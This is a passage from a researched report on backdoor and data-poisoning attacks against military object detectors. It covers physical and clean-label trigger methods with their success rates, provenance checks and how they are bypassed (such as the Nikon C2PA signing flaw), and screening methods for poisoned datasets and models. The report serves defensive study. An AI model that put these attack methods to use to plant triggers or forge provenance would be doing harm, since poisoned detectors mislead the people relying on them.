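Most of the attacks were less effective on real signs, especially those meant to hide a sign. Some of the loss may come from the change of dataset rather than from the physical trigger. The results depend heavily on the detector. Hiding a sign from Faster R-CNN almost never worked, but YOLOv5 assigned the false class to 82 percent of the physical signs and detected the true class on only 22 percent. TNO and Buhrii both used YOLO detectors for military vehicles, so the general finding that data poisoning is unreliable holds least well for the detectors most relevant here.

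In *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested backdoor attacks on detectors of traffic signs and vehicles, using videos from cars and drones. They found that ordinary poisoning with pasted triggers was not effective against detectors in the real world. Their own method, Morphing, adds images of physical triggers to the training data, and they report that it was remarkably successful. In their project videos, the trigger causes the detector to label cars as motorcycles and a give-way sign as a 110 km/h speed limit.

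Dunnett and colleagues also tested Morphing and got weaker results, with a false-class success rate of 42 to 77 percent on real signs in fixed positions. They had to adapt the method for some tests, so the two papers' results are not fully comparable. However, Morphing changed classes more successfully on real signs than on pasted ones for all four detectors, as one would expect from a method that trains on pictures of real triggers.

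Other experiments used everyday objects or heat as triggers. Chen and colleagues used reading glasses. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tested sunglasses, bandanas, tape and other objects on face recognition, and found that earrings failed as a trigger. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* uses about 11,800 video frames in which T-shirts and hats make the detector's box around a person disappear. In *Physical Backdoor*, Yin (2024) used temperature as the trigger for thermal cameras and reports attack success of up to 98.4 percent at a traffic intersection and in a parking lot.

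These results show that physical triggers can work, but overhead imagery is a harder case. Signs are flat and usually face the road, and a shirt a few meters from the camera fills many pixels. Xu and colleagues name viewpoint and change over time as the two main obstacles to physical attacks on overhead imagery. A satellite may view a marking from a different angle on each pass, and mud, snow or shadow can alter the marking between passes. Video compression discards fine detail, so it should harm small triggers more than large ones. The traffic-sign results do not isolate the effects of weather or compression.

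Physical triggers also have drawbacks for the attacker. According to *FIGhost* (2025), once in place they affect every target, which makes the attack hard to time, and someone has to remove them by hand afterwards. The enemy's analysts could also see a marking on a tank, and might connect it to the errors if their model kept labelling marked tanks as trucks.

### Triggers with correct labels

The experiments with pasted triggers and false labels assume that the attacker controls both the image and its label. Someone who can only place objects in front of enemy drones controls neither the image file nor the annotator, who will normally label the vehicle correctly. Such an attacker would need a clean-label trigger, which works even when the label is correct.

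The toy model shows why this is difficult. Suppose the trigger appears only on real trucks, all correctly labeled. The model already assigns 98.2 percent probability to the label "truck" for a clean truck, so 1 − *p* is about 0.018. The push on *w* is about 50 times weaker than for a tank with a false label, because the model can already recognize the truck from its wheels and cab. This fits NIST's observation that clean-label backdoors typically need more images. An attacker can strengthen the effect by altering the trucks to make them harder to recognize, but that again requires editing files.

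An attacker can also poison an object detector without using false labels. Detectors learn from the unlabeled parts of an image that nothing is there, so they can learn to treat a trigger in the background as a sign that no object is present. Dunnett and colleagues tested such an attack, Align, on COCO. With a trigger of fixed size, it hid 32 to 38 percent of objects, depending on the detector. Training with triggers of many sizes raised this to between 55 and 80 percent. But it also lowered the clean score of DINO, the detector on which the attack succeeded most often, from 50.4 to 38.5, a loss of nearly a quarter that a developer would probably notice.

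Doan and colleagues report that Morphing also works with clean labels, and *TransCAB* (2022) describes a clean-annotation backdoor for person detectors that is triggered by an ordinary T-shirt. Correct-looking labels therefore do not rule out a backdoor. None of these experiments tests whether a staged scene would enter an opponent's training set.

### Markings that come with a class

Researchers usually use "natural triggers" to mean everyday objects that an attacker chose on purpose, such as the T-shirt. A common object arouses no suspicion, but it may already appear in clean training images with correct labels, which lower *w* again. It may also appear in the defender's tests and reveal the backdoor. An unusual object avoids both problems but is easier for a person to notice.

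Some triggers arise without an attacker. Suppose a developer's collection includes 400 photographs of launchers from one brigade, all with a white triangle on the side, and the triangle otherwise appears only in 40 photographs of the brigade's trucks. A model that labeled every vehicle with the triangle a launcher would be right on 400 of these 440 images, or 91 percent. Test images drawn at random from the same collection would not expose the shortcut.

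In the field, this model might call any truck with a white triangle a launcher and miss launchers without one. It would behave like a backdoored model. Zhao and colleagues describe poisoning as making a model associate irrelevant or deceptive features with a label, and the triangle fits that part of the description. But nobody added the triangle to influence the model, so under the intent-based definition this is bias, or contamination at most. The remedy is to add pictures of launchers without the triangle and of other vehicles with it.

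An opponent who discovered the shortcut could paint triangles on trucks. This would be evasion, because the fault already existed. If the opponent had painted triangles on the launchers before the developer collected the pictures, in order to create the association, the same photographs would be poison.

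## Provenance checks and what each can prove

Photographs of launchers with white triangles look the same whether a brigade painted the triangles for its own reasons or an opponent painted them to be photographed. To tell the difference, a developer needs to know who took the pictures, when, and what happened to the vehicles and the files. Provenance is the record of these facts. People use the word for several different assurances, and a check that supports one may not support the others.

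### Five claims about one picture

Suppose a developer receives a drone picture labeled "tank", with a note that a certain brigade's drone took it near a certain village on May 14. Anyone who trains on it accepts five claims:

- Supplier: the brigade named in the note really sent the picture.
- Integrity: the file has not changed since a stated moment, such as the drone's landing.
- Capture: that drone's camera recorded the picture at that place and time.
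- Label: someone competent and honest chose "tank" under the developer's labeling rules.
- Scene: a tank was standing there, not an inflatable copy.

Any of these can be false while the other four are true. The scene claim is the hardest to check, because even a perfect record of how people handled the file doesn't show what was in the field. According to *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), verification can show that a signed statement has not changed since signing, but it can't reveal events that nobody recorded or establish that the scene is true.

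Fedorov conflates two of these claims when, according to Ukrinform, he treats the eVorog login as proof that the reports are good. The login supports the claim about the supplier, but an honest citizen can still unknowingly photograph a decoy.

### Logins, hashes and stored copies

A login ties a submission to an account, but a thief with a stolen phone or an owner acting under threat can send a false picture from a genuine account. Logins are most useful against poisoning after a developer has found one planted picture, because the developer can then find every other picture from the same account.

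A cryptographic hash is a short number that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, always produces a 256-bit hash, whatever the file's size. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

A developer can store a hash of each picture on arrival and compute it again before training to see whether the file has changed. This supports the integrity claim only from the moment of the first hash. If an attacker poisons a picture before then and the file doesn't change again, the hashes will still match.

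An intruder who can edit the pictures may also be able to edit the list of hashes. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends a signed, append-only ledger against this. The US National Security Agency wrote the guidance with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. In a typical ledger of this kind, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

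*h*(*i*) = H(entry *i*, *h*(*i* − 1))

H is the hash function, and entry *i* might hold the hash of a picture, its label, the annotator's name and the time. Changing an old entry changes every hash after it, so anyone who kept a copy of the latest hash would notice.

Each ledger entry has to include the label as well as the image's hash, because the hash stays the same when someone relabels a launcher as a truck. With labels recorded, a saboteur who relabels 251 launchers leaves 251 revisions in the ledger. NSA asks whoever makes a revision to sign it. It also advises developers to abandon a training run and audit the whole database if the database fails its certificate check. These measures don't stop an annotator from entering a wrong label the first time.

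The guidance for datasets of web links is that curators should publish a hash for each picture and users should discard any download that does not match. This blocks split-view poisoning but also discards many harmless pictures. In August 2022, a strict check would have rejected at least 45 percent of LAION-400M because so many of its pictures had changed. Storing the pictures themselves avoids this loss, if the curator has the space and the legal right.

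Uncurated web pages have no original version to hash. For these, NSA suggests checking for consensus, such as trusting a picture and its caption only when they appear together on many different websites. This would hamper an attacker who buys a few expired domains. It would probably not have stopped the fake picture of a destroyed American radar in Qatar, because the public spreads a popular fake for free, and websites that copy the same post do not independently confirm it.

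### Signatures made in the camera

A hash that a developer takes when a picture arrives can't show what happened to the picture before then. A camera that signs each picture as it takes it can close most of that gap. The best-known standard for this comes from C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose steering committee includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Sony and the BBC. C2PA calls its signed records Content Credentials. In October 2023, Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to produce them, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

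The camera holds a private key, along with a certificate in which an issuer vouches for the matching public key. When someone takes a photograph, the camera lists statements about it, including details of the camera, a thumbnail and a hash of the picture. It bundles references to these statements into a claim and signs the claim:

signature = Sign(private key, H(claim)), where the claim covers H(picture)

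A validator program recomputes the picture's hash and compares it with the signed one. It then tests the signature with the public key and checks that the certificate comes from an issuer on a trusted list. If everything matches, whoever controls the key signed those statements about that exact picture. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, bases trust on the signer's identity and states that it does not judge whether the provenance is "good" or "bad".

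A signature made in the camera strongly supports the claim that an image has not been altered since capture. It gives weaker support to claims about the capture itself, especially where and when it happened. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the specification mathematically and tests products that use it.

The camera's signature covers the picture, and an optional timestamp from an outside service covers the signature. The signed data doesn't refer to the timestamp, so an attacker can replace it. A research team did this, and validators displayed the new date without a warning. On Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone, the signature does not cover the GPS position, which the C2PA specification permits so that people can remove their location. The team inserted a false position, and a validator certified by C2PA's program displayed it.

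For a military developer, these faults mean an old picture could pass as recent, or a tank on a training ground could appear to be at the front.

C2PA says that validators can check a signed claim indefinitely if it has a trusted timestamp. Golaszewski and colleagues found signed media that had become unverifiable within months. One picture from a pilot program in Arizona passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. Both accounts could be true if such files lacked a trusted timestamp. Signed images may therefore become unverifiable in a dataset that a developer keeps for years.

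The team advises against relying on C2PA yet for high-stakes uses such as journalism and legal evidence. Version 2.3 of the specification includes some of the team's suggestions, but version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of the team's remaining concerns.

### The Nikon failure

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera in a firmware update on August 27, 2025. The photographer Adam Horshack soon found a flaw in the multiple-exposure mode, which combines several shots into one picture. The flaw let him make the Z6 III sign a picture taken with a camera that had no signing function. Nikon suspended the service on September 5, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025).

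PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how Horshack then got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. He converted the picture to Nikon's raw file format, grafted the data onto a file from a second Z6 III without signing, and ran the result through the multiple-exposure mode. The signed picture was an exact digital copy of the AI image, not a photograph of a screen.

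The cryptography was intact, but the camera's software had signed pixels that did not come from its own sensor, and a validator could not detect this.

Nikon's suspension stopped new certificates from being issued, but owners who already had one could keep signing pictures as long as they did not synchronize the camera with Nikon's cloud service. Nikon then announced that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued, but the common validators did not check for revoked certificates by default. When Horshack forced them to check, they correctly rejected his pictures.

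Golaszewski and colleagues (2026) report that one validator still accepted the signature on a forged Nikon picture more than six months after the revocation. Another rejected it, and neither showed that there had been a revocation. Their report dates the revocation to November 2025, but the September notice that PetaPixel quotes fits "more than six months" better.

The revocation also invalidated the credentials on genuine pictures. Nikon told its customers that the credentials on images they had already taken "cannot be used as proof of provenance". An army with 10,000 genuine pictures from such a camera would have to treat them all as unsigned, because the signatures can't distinguish them from forgeries.

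Golaszewski and colleagues report that the specification lets validators check for revocation only through an online query and forbids downloadable lists of revoked certificates. A military network with no internet connection can't make that query. A file can carry revocation information with it, but that information won't help if it was recorded before anyone discovered a fault.

An attacker may not need a software flaw, because an uncompromised signing camera pointed at a good screen or print will sign the image it captures. An opponent who recovered a crashed drone with a signing camera might also be able to use its key, though this is conjecture and depends on how well the hardware protects the key.

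### Orbits, shadows and tasking records

For satellite images, an analyst can also check the claimed time and place of capture against the satellite's orbit and the sun's position, which a forger cannot change.

A satellite 500 km up crosses the ground at about 7 km a second. If its camera can tilt 30 degrees from vertical, an airfield stays within reach for about 80 seconds on a pass directly overhead. A genuine picture from that satellite must have a timestamp within such a window. But orbit data for many satellites is public, so a careful forger can choose a time that fits.

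The supplier's tasking record is harder for an outsider to fake. It lists who ordered the picture, which satellite took it, when, and at what angle. A buyer who asks the supplier directly can expose fakes that carry the supplier's name, such as those from the account that posed as MizarVision. But the supplier writes the record, so it offers little protection against a dishonest supplier who makes the false details match the satellite's orbit.

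Shadows need no records. An object of height *h* on flat ground casts a shadow of length

*L* = *h* / tan(*e*)

where *e* is the sun's height above the horizon in degrees. At noon in the northern mid-latitudes, *e* is 90 minus the latitude plus the sun's declination, its angle north or south of the equator on that date. For a 10-meter hangar at 50 degrees north, the noon shadow is about 5 meters long in late June and 33 meters long in late December. A "December" picture with short shadows is therefore false. Shadows on flat ground should also all point the same way, which can expose a vehicle that someone pasted in from another picture.

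Shadow length can't distinguish between years, or between some dates in the same year. A hangar that casts a noon shadow of about 12 meters in late March casts one of about the same length in late September. The Tehran Times fake reused a February image of Bahrain as a picture of Qatar, and its shadows would have been consistent with any other February. They would also barely have helped distinguish the two countries, which are roughly a degree of latitude apart. The noon shadow of a 10-meter mast would be about 8.2 meters in Bahrain and 7.9 meters in Qatar, a difference of one pixel in an image with 30-centimeter pixels.

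### Who labeled it and who vouches for it

None of the checks on files and cameras shows whether the label is right. To check the label, other people have to look at the picture again, preferably without seeing the original label.

Reviewers can miss poisoned labels if they sample the wrong class. In the launcher example, a saboteur relabeled 251 of 500 launchers as "truck". A reviewer who samples pictures labeled "launcher" will see only correct labels, because the mislabeled launchers are among the trucks. If the dataset has 30,000 real trucks, a reviewer would have to check about 360 randomly chosen "trucks" for a 95 percent chance of finding even one launcher, and one wrong label would look like an ordinary mistake.

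A record of who assigned each label makes this much easier. If the saboteur's account labeled 2,000 pictures, about one in eight of its labels is wrong. Relabeling 23 pictures from that account gives the same 95 percent chance of finding an error, and finds about three errors on average. Checking all 50 accounts this way would mean relabeling 1,150 pictures. The second labelers must come from outside the group under test, or the saboteur's colleagues may check the saboteur's work.

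Relabeling can support a label only as far as the object's class is visible in the image, so it can't correct the label of a covered launcher that honest annotators also mistake for a truck.

A supplier can also certify its data, and NSA advises buyers to consider requiring a formal certification that a dataset or model is free from known compromised data. The word "known" makes this assurance much weaker, because a supplier that never checked its data can honestly sign. A company that sells footage without disclosing its origin, as Enabled Intelligence does with its Ukrainian drone video, could in principle certify the footage and still keep its sources secret.

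A supplier's promise can still establish who is responsible, and a contract can penalize a false one. But a dishonest supplier will sign as readily as an honest one, and a C2PA signature would not change that. According to *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), national cybersecurity agencies acknowledge in their guidance that the standard does not prevent legitimate signers from signing misleading statements.

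### What gets past the checks

The table lists the checks against the routes an attacker might use. An "altered file" is a picture that someone edited after capture. A "staged scene" is a decoy that the developer's own side films.

| Check | Altered file | Changed web link | False label | Dishonest supplier | Staged scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor login | No, but it names the account | No | No, but an annotator's login names the culprit | Helps trace the supplier's other pictures | No |
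| Hash or stored copy | Only edits after the hash | Yes, if the hash or copy predates the change | Only later changes, if the record covers labels | No | No |
| Signature at capture | Yes, if the camera and validator are sound | Yes, if the developer rejects unsigned pictures | No | Hinders edits, but not a misleading selection | No |
| Tasking record, orbit, shadows | Some pasted objects and false dates | Some | No | Careless forgeries | No |
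| Independent sensor | Often | Often | Sometimes | Often | Often, if it measures something the decoy lacks |
| Independent relabeling | Only if the edit looks wrong | Often, if picture and label no longer match | Yes, if the class is visible | Only for bad labels | Only if the decoy is poor |
| Supplier's promise | No | No | No | Deters some | No |

A staged scene passes nearly all provenance checks. Suppose an opponent inflates a dummy tank in a field. A drone films it with a camera that signs its footage, and the signature, time and position are all correct. The crew logs in and uploads the video, and the developer hashes it on arrival. Three annotators independently label it "tank", and the brigade truthfully certifies that it has not altered the video. The claims about supplier, integrity and capture are true, the annotators followed their rules, and the only false claim is that the scene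 shows a real tank.

Better signatures would not expose the dummy tank in this case, because every record is accurate. If a real tank would have produced an indistinguishable picture with the same records, no test that uses only the file and its records can tell the two apart. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a Microsoft study, lists this as a limitation of signed metadata: "Validated provenance does not prove content is true."

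Decoys are often not very convincing. An attentive annotator could have noticed the puffy edges on the inflatable T-72s in the footage. But this check relies on judging what the picture shows, so it gets harder as decoys improve and drones film from farther away.

The remaining option is to check what is on the ground using evidence other than the picture. A thermal camera may show whether a vehicle's engine is warm. Later passes may show whether the vehicle ever moves or leaves tracks, and wreckage after a strike shows what it was made of.

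Such evidence is rarely conclusive. Suppose one in five "tanks" in an area is a dummy, and a thermal camera finds a warm engine in 70 percent of real tanks and in 10 percent of dummies, because some dummies carry heaters. The share of dummies among the warm ones is

0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 3.4 percent

Dummies make up 43 percent of the pictures of cold objects. A developer who trains only on pictures of warm objects cuts the share of dummies from 20 percent to 3.4, but loses 42 percent of the pictures, more than half of which show real tanks. The remaining training set would also contain few tanks that had been parked overnight. These numbers are invented to illustrate a real trade-off between excluding dummies and keeping pictures of real tanks.

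A second source helps only if the dummy would not fool it in the same way. Another daylight camera, flown by another unit under another login, is formally independent but would photograph the same inflatable. It might still help if it were closer or viewed the object from a different angle. The opponent can also counter each sensor at some cost, for example with heaters or radar reflectors.

A developer could not check every frame in a large collection this way, but does not need to, because a single check is enough for 120 frames of the same dummy. Developers could reserve the effort for rare and important vehicles, where a few false examples do the most harm.

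Even a visit to the site would miss some poisoned data. When an opponent parks real trucks under a distinctive cover, or a supplier selects genuine images to mislead the model, all five claims are true. Only a comparison across the whole collection, such as statistical screening, has a chance of exposing this.

### What authorities require and what they recommend

Most of the published guidance is advisory. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) says that defense companies and owners of national security systems "are encouraged" to review the data-security guidance. *Content Credentials* (2025), which NSA wrote with British, Australian and Canadian agencies, recommends that organizations start preparing for signed media. Guidance from the DoD's chief information office says that owners of Pentagon AI systems "should" use it to choose cybersecurity controls.

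In the data-security guidance, NSA calls it impractical at present to prescribe precise methods for filtering malicious data out of web-scale collections. It advises organizations that can't check web-crawled data themselves not to use it until some infrastructure for trusting it exists. Read strictly, this would rule out much of the social media footage that small drone companies train on.

US law so far imposes duties mostly on the Pentagon itself. The defense authorization act for 2026, which took effect on December 18, 2025, has two relevant sections. Section 1512, as reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025), gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to adopt a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. The section lists model tampering and supply chain attacks among the threats but does not name data poisoning.

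According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the Secretary of Defense must develop a security framework that covers "data poisoning risks" in the supply chain, and must change the acquisition rules, or do something similar, to make contractors follow it. The framework applies to the data that developers use as well as to the finished models. The Secretary must report progress to Congress within 180 days, but the section sets no deadline for the framework itself. The Secretary must also weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

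The duty may not apply to everyone who supplies images. It covers companies that have an agreement with the Pentagon to develop, deploy, store or host its AI systems, and the definition of such systems includes their development data. A company that labels images under a direct contract would therefore probably be covered. A subcontractor that only sells footage to the main contractor has no agreement with the Pentagon, so the main contractor would have to pass the requirements on.

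The timetable is also uncertain. About three weeks before the August 31, 2026 deadline for a report to Congress under Section 1512, the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described that report as still to come. It added that on July 13 the Pentagon had suspended the next phase of its cybersecurity certification program for contractors. Section 1513 directs the Secretary to build on existing programs and names this one, so the suspension could delay rules on training data.

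Ukraine's published access rules for Avengers Labs bind the companies that apply but don't cover incoming footage. The British–Ukrainian declaration on data safeguards is not binding.

Hershkovitz urges agencies to require provenance and integrity controls during the creation of datasets and models, not only at deployment. He wants agencies to know where their data comes from and how far to trust it, and to have a plan for when it proves unreliable. In the Breaking Defense opinion piece *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing*, Mark Ginsberg calls for provenance standards for any AI model that defense or intelligence analysts use. He writes mainly about language models, and adds that it is unclear whether the Pentagon has encountered poisoning in its own systems.

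There is little evidence that anyone applies signed capture to military imagery. NSA suggests Content Credentials for satellite pictures and AI training data, but says that adding them to systems already in use "might be possible" through future firmware updates. The closest documented official use is by the US embassy in Guinea, which signs its own digital content to counter deepfakes, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *How the U.S. Embassy in Guinea fights misinformation*. An embassy wants the public to recognize its pictures, but a drone unit may not want to reveal which camera took which video.

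### What the records cost

Hashing takes little computing time. An ordinary processor can hash 500 megabytes a second, so hashing the six terabytes that OCHI's archive might gain in a day takes a little over three hours.

Old footage is a bigger problem, because nobody can now record the provenance details that were missed in 2022. NSA leaves organizations to decide whether to add credentials to media they captured earlier. A signature that a unit adds in 2026 to a video from 2022 helps show that the file hasn't changed since it was signed and identifies who vouches for it. It can't prove when, where or with what camera someone filmed the video. The alternative is to discard the early footage, but developers would then lose several years of images of vehicles, seasons and terrain.

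Screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip signatures, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Even if the record survives re-encoding, the picture no longer matches the signed hash, though it may look the same. Drone video that passes through a live stream may therefore arrive without usable credentials even if no one has tampered with it. The NSA suggests adding an invisible watermark and a searchable fingerprint, so that a user who finds a stripped copy can recover the original record. These links are less exact than a hash, and *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* warns that an attacker can craft a picture that matches another picture's fingerprint and inherits that picture's record.

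Signed pictures are still rare. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, a running count by a standards body for the news industry, found them in 15 of 6,845 sampled images (0.22 percent) by July 2026. At that rate, a developer who collected 5,000 web pictures and kept only the signed ones would have about 11 left. NSA warns against automatically trusting a picture less because it lacks credentials, since people may leave them out for privacy or because their equipment can't add them.

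Being identified can be fatal for a citizen who photographs troops in occupied territory. World Privacy Forum notes that not everyone who makes digital media wants to be identified, and that C2PA systems could in practice override the standard's own privacy guidance. A provenance record that names the photographer, the phone and the exact position would give a developer strong evidence, but it would be equally useful to an occupying army that obtained the dataset. Depersonalizing reports, as eVorog does, protects the sender but may limit what the service can trace afterwards.

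A service could keep some ability to trace images while hiding contributors' identities by replacing each account number with a code computed from that number and a secret key. The developer would see that forty pictures came from the same unnamed person, and could remove all forty if one proved false. The secret key is essential because a plain hash of a ten-digit identity number has only ten billion possible inputs, and a computer trying a billion a second would go through them all in ten seconds. Anyone who stole the key could still link the codes to people, and a photograph taken from a particular window may reveal who took it even without any record.

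## Screening datasets and trained models for poison

A developer can still examine the images and the model when provenance records are missing, or when the records are in order but an opponent staged the scene. Screening a dataset means using a program to pick out suspicious training images. Screening a model means testing the trained network for signs of a backdoor, which a developer can do even if a contractor delivers the model without its training data.

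### Searching images for patches

Liezenga and colleagues built their screening method, AutoDetect, to need only the images, so that it works with any detector. It flags suspicious pictures but does not delete them, because they may show what an opponent is attempting. The core of the method is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a compact code and then rebuilds the image from that code. An autoencoder trained on ordinary pictures rebuilds ordinary scenes better than unfamiliar patterns. The procedure has five steps:

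1. Train the autoencoder on ordinary pictures. The team used the MS COCO training images.
2. Let it rebuild a smaller set of clean images, and record the error at every pixel.
3. Slide a window of 25 by 25 pixels across each picture, which measures 320 by 320, and average the error inside the window at every position. Fit a normal distribution to these averages.
4. Rebuild a new image in the same way and find the window with the largest average error.
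5. Flag the image if that error lies above a chosen percentile of the reference distribution. The team suggests the 95th or higher.

The window moves one pixel at a time, so each picture has 296 × 296 = 87,616 window positions. The reference distribution describes single windows, but the test uses the worst of all 87,616, so a threshold at the 95th percentile won't necessarily raise an alarm on 5 percent of clean pictures. A developer has to measure the false-alarm rate on clean pictures.

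The team tested the method on two copies of every test image from three datasets, one clean and one poisoned with a colorful patch blended in at a random position. The table shows the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

| Dataset | AutoDetect | TRACE | PAD | PaDiM |
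|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS COCO | 0.965 | 0.924 | 0.633 | 0.637 |
| VOC2007 | 0.970 | 0.939 | 0.725 | 0.555 |
| MilCivVeh | 0.941 | – | 0.902 | 0.538 |

PAD finds and removes patches without needing clean images, but it ran so slowly that the team tested it on only a tenth of the COCO images and a quarter of the VOC images. PaDiM comes from factory inspection, where every picture shows nearly the same product and any deviation stands out. The team dropped three other inspection methods after they scored about 0.5 on COCO. The TRACE figures come from that method's own paper, which tested a YOLO detector's responses rather than the training images, so they are only loosely comparable with AutoDetect's.

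AutoDetect works best when the patch is as large as the window. With the 25-pixel window on COCO, the AUROC fell from 0.965 for a 25-pixel patch to 0.802 for a 20-pixel patch and 0.527 for a 15-pixel patch. It fell because AutoDetect averages the error over the window, and a 15-pixel patch covers only 225 of the window's 625 pixels, or 36 percent. If the error is ten times higher inside the patch than outside it, the window's average rises only about fourfold. Shrinking the window to 15 pixels raised the AUROC for the 15-pixel patch to 0.831 but lowered it for the 25-pixel patch to 0.853. The team doubts that such small patches can poison a model, although the smallest patch, at 10 pixels, was the most successful in one series of its own attack experiments.

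AutoDetect also found some patch designs more easily than others. A checkerboard was the easiest to find, and a picture of a banana with a white border was the hardest. The team added every patch digitally and does not know whether AutoDetect would find a physical one. The team also did not test whether a detector trained on the remaining images would be free of the backdoor.

AutoDetect ignores labels, so if a saboteur relabels 251 launchers as "truck" without changing the images, all of them pass. It may also flag harmless images. Many drone videos have crosshairs and flight data drawn over the picture, and these sharp, artificial shapes would probably raise alarms unless the reference images also contained them.

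The reference images must themselves be clean, so they still need checking for poison. For MilCivVeh the team used 99 of them, which are much easier to check by hand than a whole training set.

### When nearly every alarm is false

A test on half-poisoned data is a poor guide to a collection in which poison is rare. Suppose a dataset has 1,000,000 images, of which 100 are poisoned, and a detector catches 90 percent of the poisoned images but wrongly flags 5 percent of the clean ones. These figures are assumptions, not measurements of any product. The expected alarms are

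real alarms = 0.90 × 100 = 90

false alarms = 0.05 × 999,900 = 49,995

About 1 in 560 flagged images is poisoned, compared with 1 in 10,000 in the whole dataset. At ten seconds per image, people could check the 50,085 flagged images in about 140 hours, while checking the whole dataset would take nearly 2,800. But a reviewer who sees hundreds of harmless images for every poisoned one is likely to become careless, and may not recognize the poison even when paying attention.

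The developer could instead discard every flagged image, which would leave 10 poisoned images in the dataset and remove 5 percent of the clean ones. Images of unusual vehicles would be lost at a higher rate, because a method that looks for unusual pictures tends to flag them. If it flagged a fifth of the launcher images, a dataset with 500 of them would lose 100.

A stricter threshold cannot easily solve the problem. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about 90 of the 999,900 clean images, or 0.009 percent. That rate is more than 500 times lower, and the detector would also miss more of the poisoned images at the stricter threshold.

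Grouping the alarms by supplier is more promising. If one supplier sent all 100 poisoned images in a delivery of 2,000, that delivery would raise about 185 alarms, compared with about 100 for a clean delivery of the same size. If alarms on clean images were independent, a clean delivery's count would rarely differ from 100 by more than 20. Images from one supplier resemble each other, so real counts would vary more, but 185 would still be worth investigating. Grouping works only if the developer has recorded who sent each image, and an attacker can defeat it by spreading the poisoned images over many accounts.

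### Detecting AI-generated satellite images

Some screening programs look for signs that software generated a picture. An early study of satellite images, *Deep fake geography?* (2021), used a generative network to produce overhead pictures of a neighborhood in Tacoma, Washington, made to look like Seattle or Beijing. The fakes differed measurably from real images in color, texture and fine spatial detail, so a classifier could learn to separate them.

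Such a classifier learns the traces left by the generators it was trained on. A newer generator may leave different traces, and compression on social media can erase the fine detail that contains them. Satellite suppliers also sharpen and resample genuine pictures, which leaves artificial patterns too. A developer should therefore test the classifier on fakes from generators it was not trained on and on genuine images from the same suppliers, at the same level of compression.

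Base rates are less of an obstacle here, at least during a war, when fakes of particular sites can be common. If a search for pictures of a base returns 90 genuine images and 10 fakes, a tool with the same assumed error rates as before would flag 9 of the fakes and 4 or 5 genuine images, so about two thirds of the images it flagged would be fake.

A test for AI generation can't establish whether a picture shows what its label claims. A genuine satellite image with a false caption, such as the Tehran Times' "before" picture of the radar in Qatar, should pass the test. Developers may also add synthetic images to a training set on purpose, so failing the test doesn't prove that an image is poison.

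### Sorting images by their internal description

A trained network can provide evidence that an image's label is wrong even if the image looks normal. To find such evidence, two methods from 2018 train a model on the suspect data and then compare images that have the same label, using the numbers the model computes for each image just before choosing a class.

Activation clustering, which researchers at IBM proposed, splits the images of each class into two groups according to the activations they produce in the trained model. If the "truck" class contains both real trucks and tanks with a trigger, the model reaches the answer "truck" in two different ways, and the groups may separate cleanly. The developer then has to decide whether either group is poison. A small, well-separated group is suspicious. A stronger check is to retrain the model without that group and see how the new model classifies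 it. If the group consists of tanks with a trigger, the new model should call them tanks because it was not trained on their false labels.

Spectral signatures, from Tran, Li and Madry, give every image a score. Let *v* be an image's description, μ the average description in its class, and *u* the direction in which the descriptions vary most. Then

score = ((*v* − μ) · *u*)²

The developer removes the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as might be poisoned, and retrains the model. This works if the poison is the largest source of variation within the class.

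Screening that looks for poison along the direction of greatest variation can fail on a mixed military dataset. Suppose a share ε of a class is poisoned and the average descriptions of poisoned and clean images lie δ apart, measured in standard deviations within each group. The poison then adds ε(1 − ε)δ² to the variance along the line between them. For 100 poisoned images among 5,100 "trucks", with δ = 5, this is about 0.48. If half of the trucks were filmed in daylight and half in infrared, and the two halves lie only 2 standard deviations apart, the difference between them adds 0.25 × 4 = 1. The direction of greatest variation would then separate daylight from infrared images instead of poisoned from clean ones. The poisoned images would have to lie more than 7 standard deviations from the clean ones to outweigh the difference between cameras. Screening daylight and infrared images separately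 would remove this particular problem.

Object detectors add another difficulty. Both methods assume one label per picture, so a developer would have to compare descriptions box by box. If an attack hides vehicles by deleting their boxes, those vehicles have no label and do not appear in any class the developer could sort.

### Reconstructing the trigger from the model

With only a finished model and a few clean images, a defender can search for a trigger directly. The search keeps the model's parameters fixed and adjusts a patch instead. If *m* marks which pixels the patch covers and *t* is its content, the search minimizes

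average error of *F*((1 − *m*) × *x* + *m* × *t*) with respect to class *y*t + λ × size of *m*

over clean images *x* of other classes. The first term rewards patches that make model *F* output the suspected target class *y*t, and the second, with a weight λ, rewards small ones. Almost any model will call a tank a truck if the patch is large enough to cover the tank with a truck. In a model with a backdoor, a much smaller patch may be enough. The defender repeats the search for each class and looks for one with an unusually small patch.

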